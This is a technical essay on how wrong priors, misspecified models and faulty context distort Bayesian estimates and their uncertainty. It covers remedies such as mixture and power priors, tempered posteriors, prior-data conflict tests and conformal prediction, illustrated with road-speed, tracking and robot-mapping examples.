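Context is Key offers indirect evidence on how much useful knowledge language models hold. The researchers judged that in 35 of its tasks, a model might use facts learned in training, such as physical constants, to interpret the text. On these tasks, adding the text lowered Llama 3.1 405B's score from 0.752 to 0.191 (lower is better), compared with 0.288 for Chronos-Large. GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.692 to 0.519, so a user would have done better with Chronos, which has no background knowledge. These scores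 reflect both a model's knowledge and its ability to apply it, so a conventional model that took only a prior from GPT-4o might have done better.

Memorised data are a further risk. When Williams and colleagues prompted language models that were not trained to follow instructions, some of them reproduced forecasting datasets from memory. If a language model was trained on the power company's ten days of data, using its suggestion as a prior counts those days twice. The benchmark's designers reduced this risk by preferring data from after the models' training, and by shifting dates or adding noise in 25 tasks. A test of elicited priors needs similar precautions, because a model that has memorised the answers will appear more accurate and better calibrated than it would on new data.

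## What happens when the context is wrong

The overconfident prior in the electricity example cut the coverage of 95% intervals to 53%. More data would have corrected that error, but some errors in context persist no matter how much data is added.

### Four faults

Consider a system that uses a roadside sensor to estimate the average speed on a road. The true average is 70 km/h, and individual speeds vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 km/h. A traffic engineer, relying on an old speed limit, also gives the system a prior for the average. There are four ways for this setup to be wrong:

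- The prior has the wrong centre: 50 km/h, with a standard deviation of 5.
- The prior is too narrow: 50 km/h again, but with a standard deviation of 1.
- The prior excludes the truth: it treats all averages up to 60 km/h as equally likely and higher ones as impossible.
- The model of the process is wrong: the prior is flat, but the sensor reads 5 km/h low and the model assumes it is accurate.

The table shows the estimate and its stated standard deviation, assuming the readings average exactly 70 km/h, or 65 km/h with the faulty sensor.

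| Fault | 4 vehicles | 100 vehicles | 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong centre | 60.0 ± 3.5 | 69.2 ± 1.0 | 70.0 ± 0.1 |
| Too narrow | 50.8 ± 1.0 | 60.0 ± 0.7 | 69.8 ± 0.1 |
| Truth excluded | 58.1 ± 1.7 | 59.9 ± 0.1 | 60.0 ± 0.001 |
| Wrong model | 65.0 ± 5.0 | 65.0 ± 1.0 | 65.0 ± 0.1 |

More data will correct a prior that is too narrow or has the wrong centre, because the prior has only the weight of a fixed number of measured vehicles. A prior with a standard deviation of 5 km/h has the weight of 4 vehicles, and one with a standard deviation of 1 km/h has the weight of 100. A wrong centre does little harm if the prior is wide, as in the electricity example. CoverNet's plain pre-training was like a prior that is too narrow, because it taught the network the drivable-area rule too strongly.

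Data cannot correct a prior that gives the truth zero probability, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood. As data accumulate, the estimate moves to the edge of the range the prior allows, and its stated error shrinks. If the prior gives the truth even a tiny positive probability, enough data can overcome it. A typical vehicle raises the odds of an average of 70 over one of 60 by a factor of about 1.6, so about 28 vehicles are enough to cancel prior odds of a million to one against 70.

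More data will not fix a wrong model either. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, point out that enough data can overcome a prior that conflicts with them, but a wrong model has to be changed. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field, draws the same distinction. But a tracker that sees each vehicle only once or twice may never get enough data to overcome the prior.

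### Confidence in the closest wrong model

Statisticians have worked out what happens to a wrong model as data accumulate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up within a particular set of parameter values. The set depends on the model, on the values the prior allows, and on the true distribution of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the allowed values that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution $p_0$:

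$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(X)\bigr]$$

$\theta^*$ is the value with the lowest expected NLL among those the prior allows. In the speed example, it is 60 km/h for the prior that excludes the truth and 65 km/h for the faulty sensor.

Berk also showed that there may be several such values and that the posterior need not settle on one of them. For example, a system might assume that the share of vehicles turning left at a junction is either 30% or 70%, when it is actually 50%. The two values are equally wrong, so which one fits the data better depends on chance. After 1,000 vehicles, there is an 87% chance that the system gives one of them more than 99% probability, and it can later switch to favoring the other.

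The width of the intervals can be wrong too. According to Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, the posterior for a smooth model with $n$ independent observations is approximately Gaussian with covariance $V^{-1}/n$, where $V$ is the curvature of the expected NLL at $\theta^*$. The estimate itself varies from sample to sample with covariance

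$$\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1} B\, V^{-1}$$

where $B$ is the covariance of the gradient of the log-likelihood. If the model is correct, $B = V$ and the two covariances are equal. Otherwise they generally differ, and the intervals can be too narrow or too wide.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a Gaussian model that assumes the wrong variance. If the standard deviation of speeds is 30 km/h and the model assumes 10, its 95% intervals contain the true average only 49% of the time, whatever the sample size. The sensor that reads 5 km/h low also shifts the centre of the estimate, so coverage falls from 83% after four vehicles to 0.1% after 100, and collecting more data makes calibration worse.

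### An experiment with harmless-looking data

Theorems about the posterior concentrating on the closest wrong model need conditions that can fail in ordinary problems. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) demonstrated this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* using linear regression, which models an outcome as a weighted sum of input variables plus Gaussian noise. They averaged over models with up to 50 variables, using a prior that favoured models with fewer variables. Only four variables affected the outcome.

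In one version of the experiment, every assumption was correct. In the other, a coin toss decided whether each data point was "easy", meaning that all its variables and its outcome were exactly zero. The remaining points had twice the usual noise variance, which kept the average variance the same. The model's assumption of constant noise was now wrong, but the best available model still had the right four variables and weights, and it predicted the easy points exactly.

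Standard Bayesian inference did very well when the model was correct and badly when the data included the easy points. With the easy points, it selected too many variables, predicted poorly, and underestimated its squared errors. It recovered only with very large samples. Allowing up to 100 variables meant that recovery took even more data, although the extra variables made almost no difference when the assumptions were correct.

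The failure comes from averaging over models. At the easy points all the variables are zero, so models with different weights make nearly the same prediction. Elsewhere they disagree, and this disagreement resembles the uneven noise. The averaged forecast can therefore have a lower log loss than the best single model despite a larger squared error, so a study that reported only log loss would have missed the problem.

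Grünwald and van Ommen call their setup "evilly chosen" and say it is unclear how often such failures occur with real data. But uneven noise is common. For example, a radar's position error usually grows with distance.

### A machine without friction

Physical equations are also context, and they usually leave something out. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied the consequences using a simple machine that turns effort $x$ into work $y$. The model is $y = \beta x$, where the efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is

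$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

The model is nearly right for small efforts, but at an effort of 4 it predicts 2.60 units of work when the machine produces 2.17. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives these estimates of $\beta$, with their stated standard deviations, from a model that ignores friction:

| Observations | Efforts of 0.1–2 | Efforts of 0.1–4 | Efforts of 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
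| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With 91 observations at efforts of 2 to 6, the estimate differs from the true efficiency by 17 times its stated standard deviation. The best-fitting value also depends on which efforts were observed, so an engineer who calibrates the machine under heavy loads will get a different "efficiency" from one who uses light loads.

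A common remedy is to add an unknown function $\delta(x)$ for the model's error, called the model discrepancy:

$$z_i = \beta x_i + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a measurement and $\varepsilon_i$ is its random error. The standard choice for $\delta$ is a Gaussian process with mean zero, which assumes that the discrepancy is smooth and as likely to be positive as negative. This choice made predictions accurate within the range of the data. The interval for $\beta$ became much wider and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value.

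Data cannot separate the efficiency $\beta$ from the discrepancy $\delta$, because for any value of $\beta$, some discrepancy makes the model fit perfectly. With $\beta = 0.65$, the discrepancy is −0.03 at an effort of 1 and −0.43 at an effort of 4. With $\beta = 0.57$, it is +0.05 and −0.11 at the same efforts. A prior that gives more weight to small discrepancies of either sign therefore favours 0.57, which is wrong.

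Friction causes no loss at zero effort and a growing loss as effort increases, so the discrepancy $\delta$ must start at zero and then fall. This rules out an efficiency of 0.57, for which $\delta$ first rises. When Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan built such facts into the prior for $\delta$, they recovered the true efficiency. Their correction relied on additional context, which could also have been wrong.

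Predictions outside the range of the data require knowledge of how the discrepancy behaves there, which is harder to get. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools with it. A model fitted to 91 early temperature readings predicted that the peak would come at time 5.0 ± 0.5, but it came at 2.2. The same limit applies to hybrid filters that learn a correction to the equations of motion, because data from calm weather provide little information about the correction needed in a storm.

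The problem remains open. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) calls characterising the discrepancy a central challenge. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) includes an example in which modelling the discrepancy captures it accurately and keeps it from distorting the physical parameter, but acknowledges that the correlation assumed in the example may be optimistic in practice.

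### Mixture priors

A designer who suspects that a prior may be wrong can mix it with a vaguer one:

$$p(\theta) = (1-w)\,p_{\text{expert}}(\theta) + w\,p_{\text{vague}}(\theta)$$

After data $y$ arrive, the weight of the vague component becomes

$$w' = \frac{w\,m_{\text{vague}}(y)}{w\,m_{\text{vague}}(y) + (1-w)\,m_{\text{expert}}(y)}$$

where $m(y)$ is the probability density that each component gave to the data in advance. If the expert's component predicted the data badly, its weight falls. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, developed such priors for medicine. Results from earlier trials can reduce the number of patients a new trial needs, but they may mislead if the new patients are different.

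In the speed example, the engineer's prior of 50 ± 5 km/h might have a weight of 90%. The vague component then has a weight of 10%, with the same centre and a standard deviation of 30 km/h. The readings again average 70 km/h.

| Vehicles | Weight of vague component | Mixture prior | Engineer's prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 55.9 ± 7.3 | 54.0 ± 4.5 |
| 4 | 53% | 65.0 ± 6.4 | 60.0 ± 3.5 |
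| 16 | 91% | 69.5 ± 2.7 | 66.0 ± 2.2 |

After four vehicles, the mixture's error is 0.8 of its stated standard deviation, compared with 2.8 for the engineer's prior alone. The mixture's stated standard deviation also stays high while it is unclear which component is right. If the engineer had been correct and the readings had averaged 50 km/h, protecting against a wrong prior in this way would have raised the stated standard deviation after four vehicles only from 3.5 to 3.6 km/h.

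The mixture works less well when the expert is only moderately wrong. If the true average and the readings were 60 km/h, the vague component's weight would fall to 6% after four vehicles, and the estimate would be 55.3 ± 3.8 km/h. The vague component can also be too vague. With a standard deviation of 3,000 km/h, it would spread its probability over absurd speeds, and its weight after four readings averaging 70 km/h would be only 1%. Designers therefore need a rough idea of how wrong an expert can be. The road tracker uses the same kind of mixture, with the off-road hypothesis as its vague component.

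### Power priors and tempered posteriors

A power prior weakens context by a fixed amount. If the context consists of earlier data $D_0$, the prior becomes

$$p(\theta \mid D_0) \propto p_0(\theta)\,p(D_0 \mid \theta)^{a}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

where $p_0$ is the prior before those data. Setting $a$ to 1 counts the earlier data fully, and setting it to 0 ignores them. For a Gaussian prior, the same idea means dividing the variance by $a$. With $a = 0.25$, the engineer's prior counts as one vehicle instead of four, and four readings averaging 70 km/h give 66.0 ± 4.5.

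Unlike the mixture, a fixed power weakens right and wrong context equally. If the engineer is right, the stated error after four vehicles is 4.5 km/h instead of 3.5. Designers can estimate $a$ from the new data, but one small sample is weak evidence of whether the old data are relevant. A record of how often similar context was wrong is a better guide. For example, the patrol-boat labels did more harm than good once more than about a fifth of them were wrong.

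A tempered posterior weakens the new data instead:

$$p_w(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)^{w}$$

Raising the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1 widens the posterior and can correct overconfidence caused by a wrong model. If speeds vary by 30 km/h but the model assumes 10, setting $w$ to 1/9 restores the right coverage in large samples. But tempering also gives a wrong prior more influence. With $w = 0.5$, the engineer's prior and four readings give 56.7 ± 4.1, which is 3.3 stated standard deviations from the truth, compared with 2.8 without tempering. Choosing between a power prior and a tempered posterior therefore requires knowing whether the prior or the model is wrong.

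Tempering also does not correct a biased model. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) gives a large-sample theory of tempered posteriors that assumes they still concentrate around the closest wrong model. With the sensor that reads 5 km/h low, a 95% interval centred on 65 includes 70 only if the designer gives the 10,000 readings the weight of no more than about 15 vehicles, which discards nearly all their information.

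The right $w$ is also hard to find. Jewson lists several methods, including one that aims for correct coverage in repeated samples, and notes that a single $w$ cannot in general give every parameter the right uncertainty. Grünwald and van Ommen propose SafeBayes, which tries a range of powers, predicts each data point from the earlier ones, and selects the power with the lowest total loss. It measures loss by averaging the losses of the individual models in the posterior, rather than taking the loss of their averaged forecast. In the regression experiment, SafeBayes did far better than standard inference when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. It requires repeating the analysis for each power, 25 times in the main experiment.

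### Keeping uncertainty when no single model fits

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, argue that when a model cannot explain the data, more data of the same kind should not make scientists confident in one setting of that model. Let $Q$ be a distribution over parameter values and $\Pi$ the prior. Standard Bayesian inference chooses the $Q$ that minimises

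$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \log p_\theta(x_i)\, dQ(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi)$$

The proposed method moves the average inside the logarithm:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \int p_\theta(x_i)\, dQ(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi)$$

It therefore scores the combined forecast instead of each model separately. For example, half the vehicles on a road might be lorries averaging 50 km/h and half cars averaging 90 km/h, both with a standard deviation of 10 km/h. A model that allows only one average settles on 70 km/h as data accumulate, and predicts that 0.6% of vehicles exceed 95 km/h, when the true share is 15%. The new method would put half its weight on 50 km/h and half on 90 km/h, which gives the right share. When the model is correct, the new method concentrates on a single value, as standard inference does.

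The method takes more computation because it has no simple rule for updating an earlier result with one new observation. It also would not correct the sensor that reads low, since a model with an average of 65 km/h already predicts that sensor's readings perfectly. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) applies a similar prediction-oriented approach to scientific models with errors in their equations. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the idea to detect a wrong model, but finding which part is wrong is still an open problem.

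### Wrong assumptions in Bayesian deep learning

The same questions arise for neural networks, which have far more parameters. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studied deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the long-term reward of each action. In the paper's Bayesian version, the agent samples networks from a posterior and uses them to decide which actions to explore. The paper found the cold posterior effect described earlier. In four simple video games, agents earned higher rewards when their posteriors were artificially sharpened. When a model is wrong, statisticians usually recommend widening the posterior instead.

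The researchers found faults in both the prior and the likelihood. Trained networks had extreme weights more often than the usual Gaussian prior implies. A heavier-tailed Laplace prior raised rewards without retuning. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on related tasks raised rewards further and almost removed the benefit of sharpening in three games.

The usual likelihood assumes that the network's prediction errors are Gaussian, but statistical tests rejected this for all 19 tasks. When the researchers used the errors' measured distribution instead, the unsharpened posterior beat the fully sharpened one in three games. However, every version earned less than the agents with only an improved prior, and in the fourth game the agent learned nothing. The researchers suggest that the more realistic likelihood made training harder. A more accurate assumption may therefore not produce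 a better system. The study measured rewards, so it does not show whether the uncertainty became better calibrated.

### Tests for conflict between prior and data

A system can also check whether its context fits the data before relying on it. Evans and Moshonov compare the data with the distribution that the prior predicted for them. For $n$ readings with average $\bar{y}$ and noise $\sigma$, and a Gaussian prior with mean $\theta_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the P-value is

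$$2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\bar{y} - \theta_0|}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2/n}}\right)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A small value means that such data would be surprising if the prior were right. With the engineer's prior of 50 ± 5 km/h and readings averaging 70 km/h, the P-value is 0.07 for one vehicle, 0.005 for four and about 0.00006 for very large samples. One reading is weak evidence even against a prior that is wrong by four standard deviations.

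The method also works for counts. In one of Evans and Moshonov's examples, the prior for a success rate is Beta(5, 20), which has a mean of 20%. Nine successes in ten trials give a P-value of 0.0001, while one success gives 0.74.

They recommend testing the model first, because a test of the prior assumes that the model is correct. Suppose the engineer's prior of 70 ± 1 km/h is right, but the sensor reads 5 km/h low. If one hundred readings average 65 km/h, the test of the prior gives a P-value of 0.0004, even though the prior is right. With a mixture prior, the estimate would then follow the faulty readings instead of the correct context.

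A very vague prior passes the test with almost any data, so passing is not evidence that the prior is useful. More elaborate methods can help locate a conflict. In *Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking*, Nott, Seah and colleagues (2021) place the prior within a larger family and test whether the data favour a change in a particular direction, which can reveal the nature of the conflict. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* covers models that combine several sources of data, where any source may disagree with the prior, the model's assumptions or another source.

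### One surprising reading

A conflict between the context and the input is hardest to interpret when there is only one input. If a sensor reports a vehicle at 110 km/h on a road where the map gives a limit of 50 km/h, the map may be outdated, the sensor may have failed, or the driver may be going that fast. The operator should correct the map in the first case, ignore the reading in the second, and warn other drivers in the third.

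The answer depends on how common each explanation is. Assume that 1 road in 500 has an outdated limit on the map, and that 10% of readings on such roads are near 110 km/h. The sensor garbles 1 reading in 1,000, and 5% of garbled readings fall in that range. About 1 driver in 10,000 goes that fast on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. The probabilities are then 57% for an outdated map, 29% for a speeding driver and 14% for a garbled reading. Different rates could change the ranking.

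Further readings can resolve some of the ambiguity. If the next 20 vehicles travel at about 50 km/h, the map is probably right, but a speeding driver remains twice as likely as a garbled reading. If the next vehicles also appear to travel at 110 km/h, the map may be outdated or the sensor may have a lasting fault. A second sensor of a different type could distinguish these cases. A tracker whose gate discards surprising readings would lose this evidence.

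Testing every input separately also produces false alarms. With a threshold of 1%, a sensor that measures 10,000 vehicles a day would flag about 100 of them even if the map, the sensor and the model were all correct.

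## Coverage guarantees that do not depend on the prior

Mixture priors and conflict tests limit the harm from wrong context by correcting the prior. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, instead uses errors on earlier cases to set the size of the predicted region, without changing the prior. The region then reaches its target coverage even if the prior and the model are wrong, but only on average across cases and only if new cases resemble the earlier ones.

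### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, keeps some data aside for calibration. Suppose a tracker combines a 10 m sensor with the 3 m road prior to estimate each vehicle's distance from the road's centre. Its engineers want 90% regions, and they know the true positions of 99 vehicles that played no part in building the tracker. They proceed as follows:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly an outcome fits a prediction. Here it is the absolute error in metres.
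2. Calculate the score for each of the 99 calibration vehicles.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of scores and $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 4.7 m.
4. For each new vehicle, include every position whose score would be no higher than this threshold, which means every position within 4.7 m of the estimate.

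The guarantee requires the 99 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of taking each of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give the general result for independent cases from one distribution:

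$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Here $C(X_{n+1})$ is the region for the new input. The upper bound also requires that no scores are tied. Neither bound requires Gaussian noise or a correct motion model.

The coverage probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 scores, the coverage of a particular threshold has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Coverage is below 90% for 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for 6%. In tests on nuScenes trajectories with 1,000 calibration cases, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that split conformal prediction met its 90% target on average, but not the stricter requirement that at least 90% of calibration sets reach 90% coverage. With 99 scores, using the 94th smallest as the threshold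 instead of the 90th would satisfy that requirement but produce a larger region.

Robot data often violate exchangeability because they are correlated in space and time. *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (2026) states that this pushes the coverage of each robot's map below the target, and proposes recovering it by fusing the maps of a team. Planning ahead may cause another violation. A robot has no camera images of places it has yet to reach, so the method in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) generates substitutes from the robot's map. The paper acknowledges that these may not be exchangeable with the calibration images.

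### How a prior changes the width

The guarantee holds for any score fixed before calibration, so designers can include context in the score without losing coverage. *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control* (Hoff, 2021) shows that, among conformal regions with the same constant coverage, the smallest on average under the prior comes from scoring each possible outcome by its posterior predictive density. This is the density a Bayesian model assigns to the outcome given the data.

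Hoff also derived a version for Gaussian data, which shows the effect of the prior clearly. Consider the traffic engineer's prior of 50 km/h for the average speed on a road, with four readings and a known standard deviation of 10 km/h between vehicles. These are the 90% intervals for the next vehicle's speed:

| Method and prior | Width if readings average 50 | Width if readings average 70 | Coverage if the true average is 70 |
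|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 36.8 km/h | 36.8 km/h | 90% |
| Bayesian, 50 ± 5 | 34.9 km/h | 34.9 km/h | 76% |
| Bayesian, 50 ± 1 | 33.1 km/h | 33.1 km/h | 39% |
| Hoff's method, 50 ± 5 | 33.6 km/h | 44.4 km/h | 90% |
| Hoff's method, 50 ± 1 | 31.3 km/h | 56.3 km/h | 90% |

With Hoff's method, a wrong prior makes the interval wider but does not reduce its coverage. Compared with using no prior, the more confident prior makes the interval 15% narrower when the prior is right and 53% wider when it is wrong. An unusually wide interval is also a sign that the prior and the readings conflict. The Bayesian interval gives no such sign because its width is the same whether the prior is right or wrong.

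Even an accurate prior can narrow the intervals only modestly. In Hoff's regression example with 75 coefficients, it narrowed them by about 10% at best. A prior with a quarter of the correct variance still helped when the coefficients were small, but when they were large it could make the intervals wider than they would be with no prior.

*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) made the conformal version practical for ordinary Bayesian models. It uses full conformal prediction, which needs no separate calibration set. This method adds each candidate outcome to the data, refits the model and checks how the candidate's score ranks among the scores of the existing data points. Testing 100 candidates would normally require 100 fits for every prediction. Fong and Holmes instead fit the model once, draw samples of its parameters, and for each candidate give more weight to the samples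 that make it likely.

They tested this on diabetes records from 442 patients, with a coverage target of 80%. With a reasonable prior, Bayesian intervals had 80.6% coverage. A prior that strongly favoured low noise reduced this to 56.3%, while the conformal intervals stayed at 80.9%. The bad prior didn't widen the conformal intervals, which averaged 1.87 in width with either prior. This is probably because only the ranking of scores matters, and a Gaussian model that assumes too little noise still ranks outcomes by their distance from the prediction. In the speed example, the prior was wrong about the centre, which does change the ranking.

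Coverage close to the target can also be unhelpful. On breast cancer data with a target of 80%, the Bayesian sets contained the right diagnosis 99% of the time and the conformal sets 81% of the time. But the conformal sets contained an average of only 0.81 diagnoses, so at least 19% of them were empty.

### Context that goes wrong after calibration

Conformal prediction can correct for a wrong map only if the map was wrong in the same way during calibration. If the tracker's map was already shifted sideways by 6 m when the engineers calibrated it, the errors for the 99 vehicles include the effect of that shift. The threshold therefore rises from about 4.7 to 9.2 m, and coverage stays at 90%. The region is still much narrower than the ±16.4 m needed with the sensor alone.

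If the road moves 6 m after calibration, the threshold stays at 4.7 m and coverage falls to 39%. Engineers should therefore calibrate with maps as old and faulty as those the system will use, and recalibrate when the error rate changes.

### What average coverage hides

A coverage of 90% can consist of 95% on open roads and 60% at junctions, if one vehicle in seven is at a junction. Fong and Holmes showed a similar problem in a simulation with five groups whose noise differed, although the Bayesian model assumed it was the same. The target was again 80%:

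| Group | Noise (standard deviation) | Bayesian coverage | Conformal coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 83% | 79% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 52% | 81% | 3.61 | 7.27 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 97% | 82% | 3.59 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 100% | 84% | 3.57 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 83% | 80% | 3.61 | 3.47 |
| All | – | 83% | 81% | 3.61 | 3.65 |

The Bayesian intervals seemed slightly too wide overall but missed almost half the outcomes in group 2. The conformal method ranked scores separately within each group. This doubled the width of the intervals in group 2 and made those in group 4 much narrower, with almost no change in the average width.

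Context can define such groups. A map shows which vehicles are at junctions, and a weather report shows which trips took place in rain. Each group needs enough data. For a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets an infinite region, because the required rank exceeds the number of scores. The guarantee applies to the groups as labelled, so if the map shows some junctions as open road, vehicles there count as being on open road, and their coverage may be much lower than 90%.

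Separate calibration, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, does not allow groups to overlap, but a junction can also be wet and dark. Gibbs and colleagues solved this by replacing the single threshold with a sum of adjustments, one for each group a case belongs to. They fit the adjustments with quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average, and include the new case in the fit with each possible score. For every group $G$ in a collection $\mathcal{G}$, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, for continuous scores, at most

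$$1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)}$$

With five groups and 999 calibration cases, one in seven of them at a junction, coverage at junctions is between 90% and 93.5%. The guarantee still holds if the mix of groups changes, for example when a car moves from motorways to a city centre, as long as the cases within each group stay the same.

Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every individual input would be better still, but it is impossible without further assumptions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that a method with this property for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length at any input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. Past cases alone cannot show how uncertain the outcome is at such an input, because the uncertainty there could differ from that at every input observed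 so far. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explores requirements that are weaker than this but stronger than average coverage. Designers therefore have to supply side knowledge by choosing which groups of inputs matter.

*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a map to calibrate separately for different driving scenarios and to measure errors along and across a route. However, its score uses whichever predicted path turns out to be closest in each direction. One path may match the distance travelled while another matches the sideways position, so the intervals around any single path may have lower coverage than the target.

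Regions can also adapt without an explicit map. *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses similar past trips to predict where taxis in Porto will be after 300 m. It draws two possible positions for a taxi on a through-road and up to eight near a junction. This reduced the average area of the regions by 12–37% compared with drawing the same number everywhere, while coverage stayed at about 90%.

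### Weighted conformal prediction

For pure covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration score by

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in the new setting}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in the calibration setting}}$$

and take the threshold from the weighted scores. The new case also gets a weight, attached to an infinite score.

Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 m on open roads and 2.3 m at junctions, and the share of vehicles at junctions rises from one in seven to one in two. Each junction case then gets a weight of 3.5 and each open-road case a weight of 0.58. With plenty of calibration data, the results are:

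| Method | Region on open roads | Region at junctions | Coverage on open roads | Coverage at junctions | Average coverage in the new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | ±2.0 m | ±2.0 m | 95% | 60% | 78% |
| Weighted | ±3.0 m | ±3.0 m | 99.7% | 80% | 90% |
| Separate groups | ±1.6 m | ±3.8 m | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Weighting restores average coverage but still leaves junctions undercovered. It also requires the right weights. If 80% of vehicles in the new area are actually at junctions, average coverage with these weights is 84%. Calibrating each group separately does not require knowing the new mix, so it is safer when the map identifies the relevant groups and each has enough data. Weighting is more useful when the shift involves many continuous quantities that do not divide neatly into groups.

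Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target. Ordinary split conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with an artificial shift. Under the same shift, coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled inputs. Weighting made coverage vary more between trials because uneven weights reduce the effective amount of data. In the junction example, the effective size of the calibration set is only about half its actual size.

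Explicit context can supply the weights when there are too few new inputs to estimate them. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants predictions for its patients but will not disclose which of them have a sensitive attribute. If it reports only the proportion who have it, another hospital can calculate the weights, provided that patients who match on the attribute are otherwise alike in both hospitals. Weighting cannot help with conditions missing from the calibration data, such as snow, or with a change in how drivers behave at a junction.

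### Conformalised semantic maps

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to maps that a robot builds as it moves. A semantic map gives each square of ground a probability for each label, such as "tree" or "person". The robot had to reach a goal while staying at least 4 m from people, 2 m from trucks, 1 m from cars and 0.5 m from trees.

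The score for an environment is one minus the lowest probability given to the true label of any observed square, at any time, on any of ten sampled paths. Using one score per environment avoids treating neighbouring squares as independent. For each square in a new environment, the robot keeps every label whose probability meets the calibrated threshold and plans for the one that requires the most distance. If it finds no safe path, it explores to reduce the uncertainty.

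The team calibrated the method in 50 simulated environments and tested it in 61 others. One baseline treated the map's probabilities as accurate, and the other used only the most likely label. "Map correct" means that every label set contained the true label throughout the mission.

| Method | Target | Map correct | Mission succeeded | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
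| Conformal | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Probabilities taken at face value | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label | – | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

This is much more direct evidence on calibration than the studies of learned road maps. The map's own probabilities were badly overconfident, often because trees partly hid a person and the map labelled the square "tree". Missions succeeded more often than the maps were correct because a wrong label does not always bring the robot too close to anything. With 61 environments, the conformal success rates have standard errors of 2–4 percentage points, so the shortfall at the 95% target may be due to chance.

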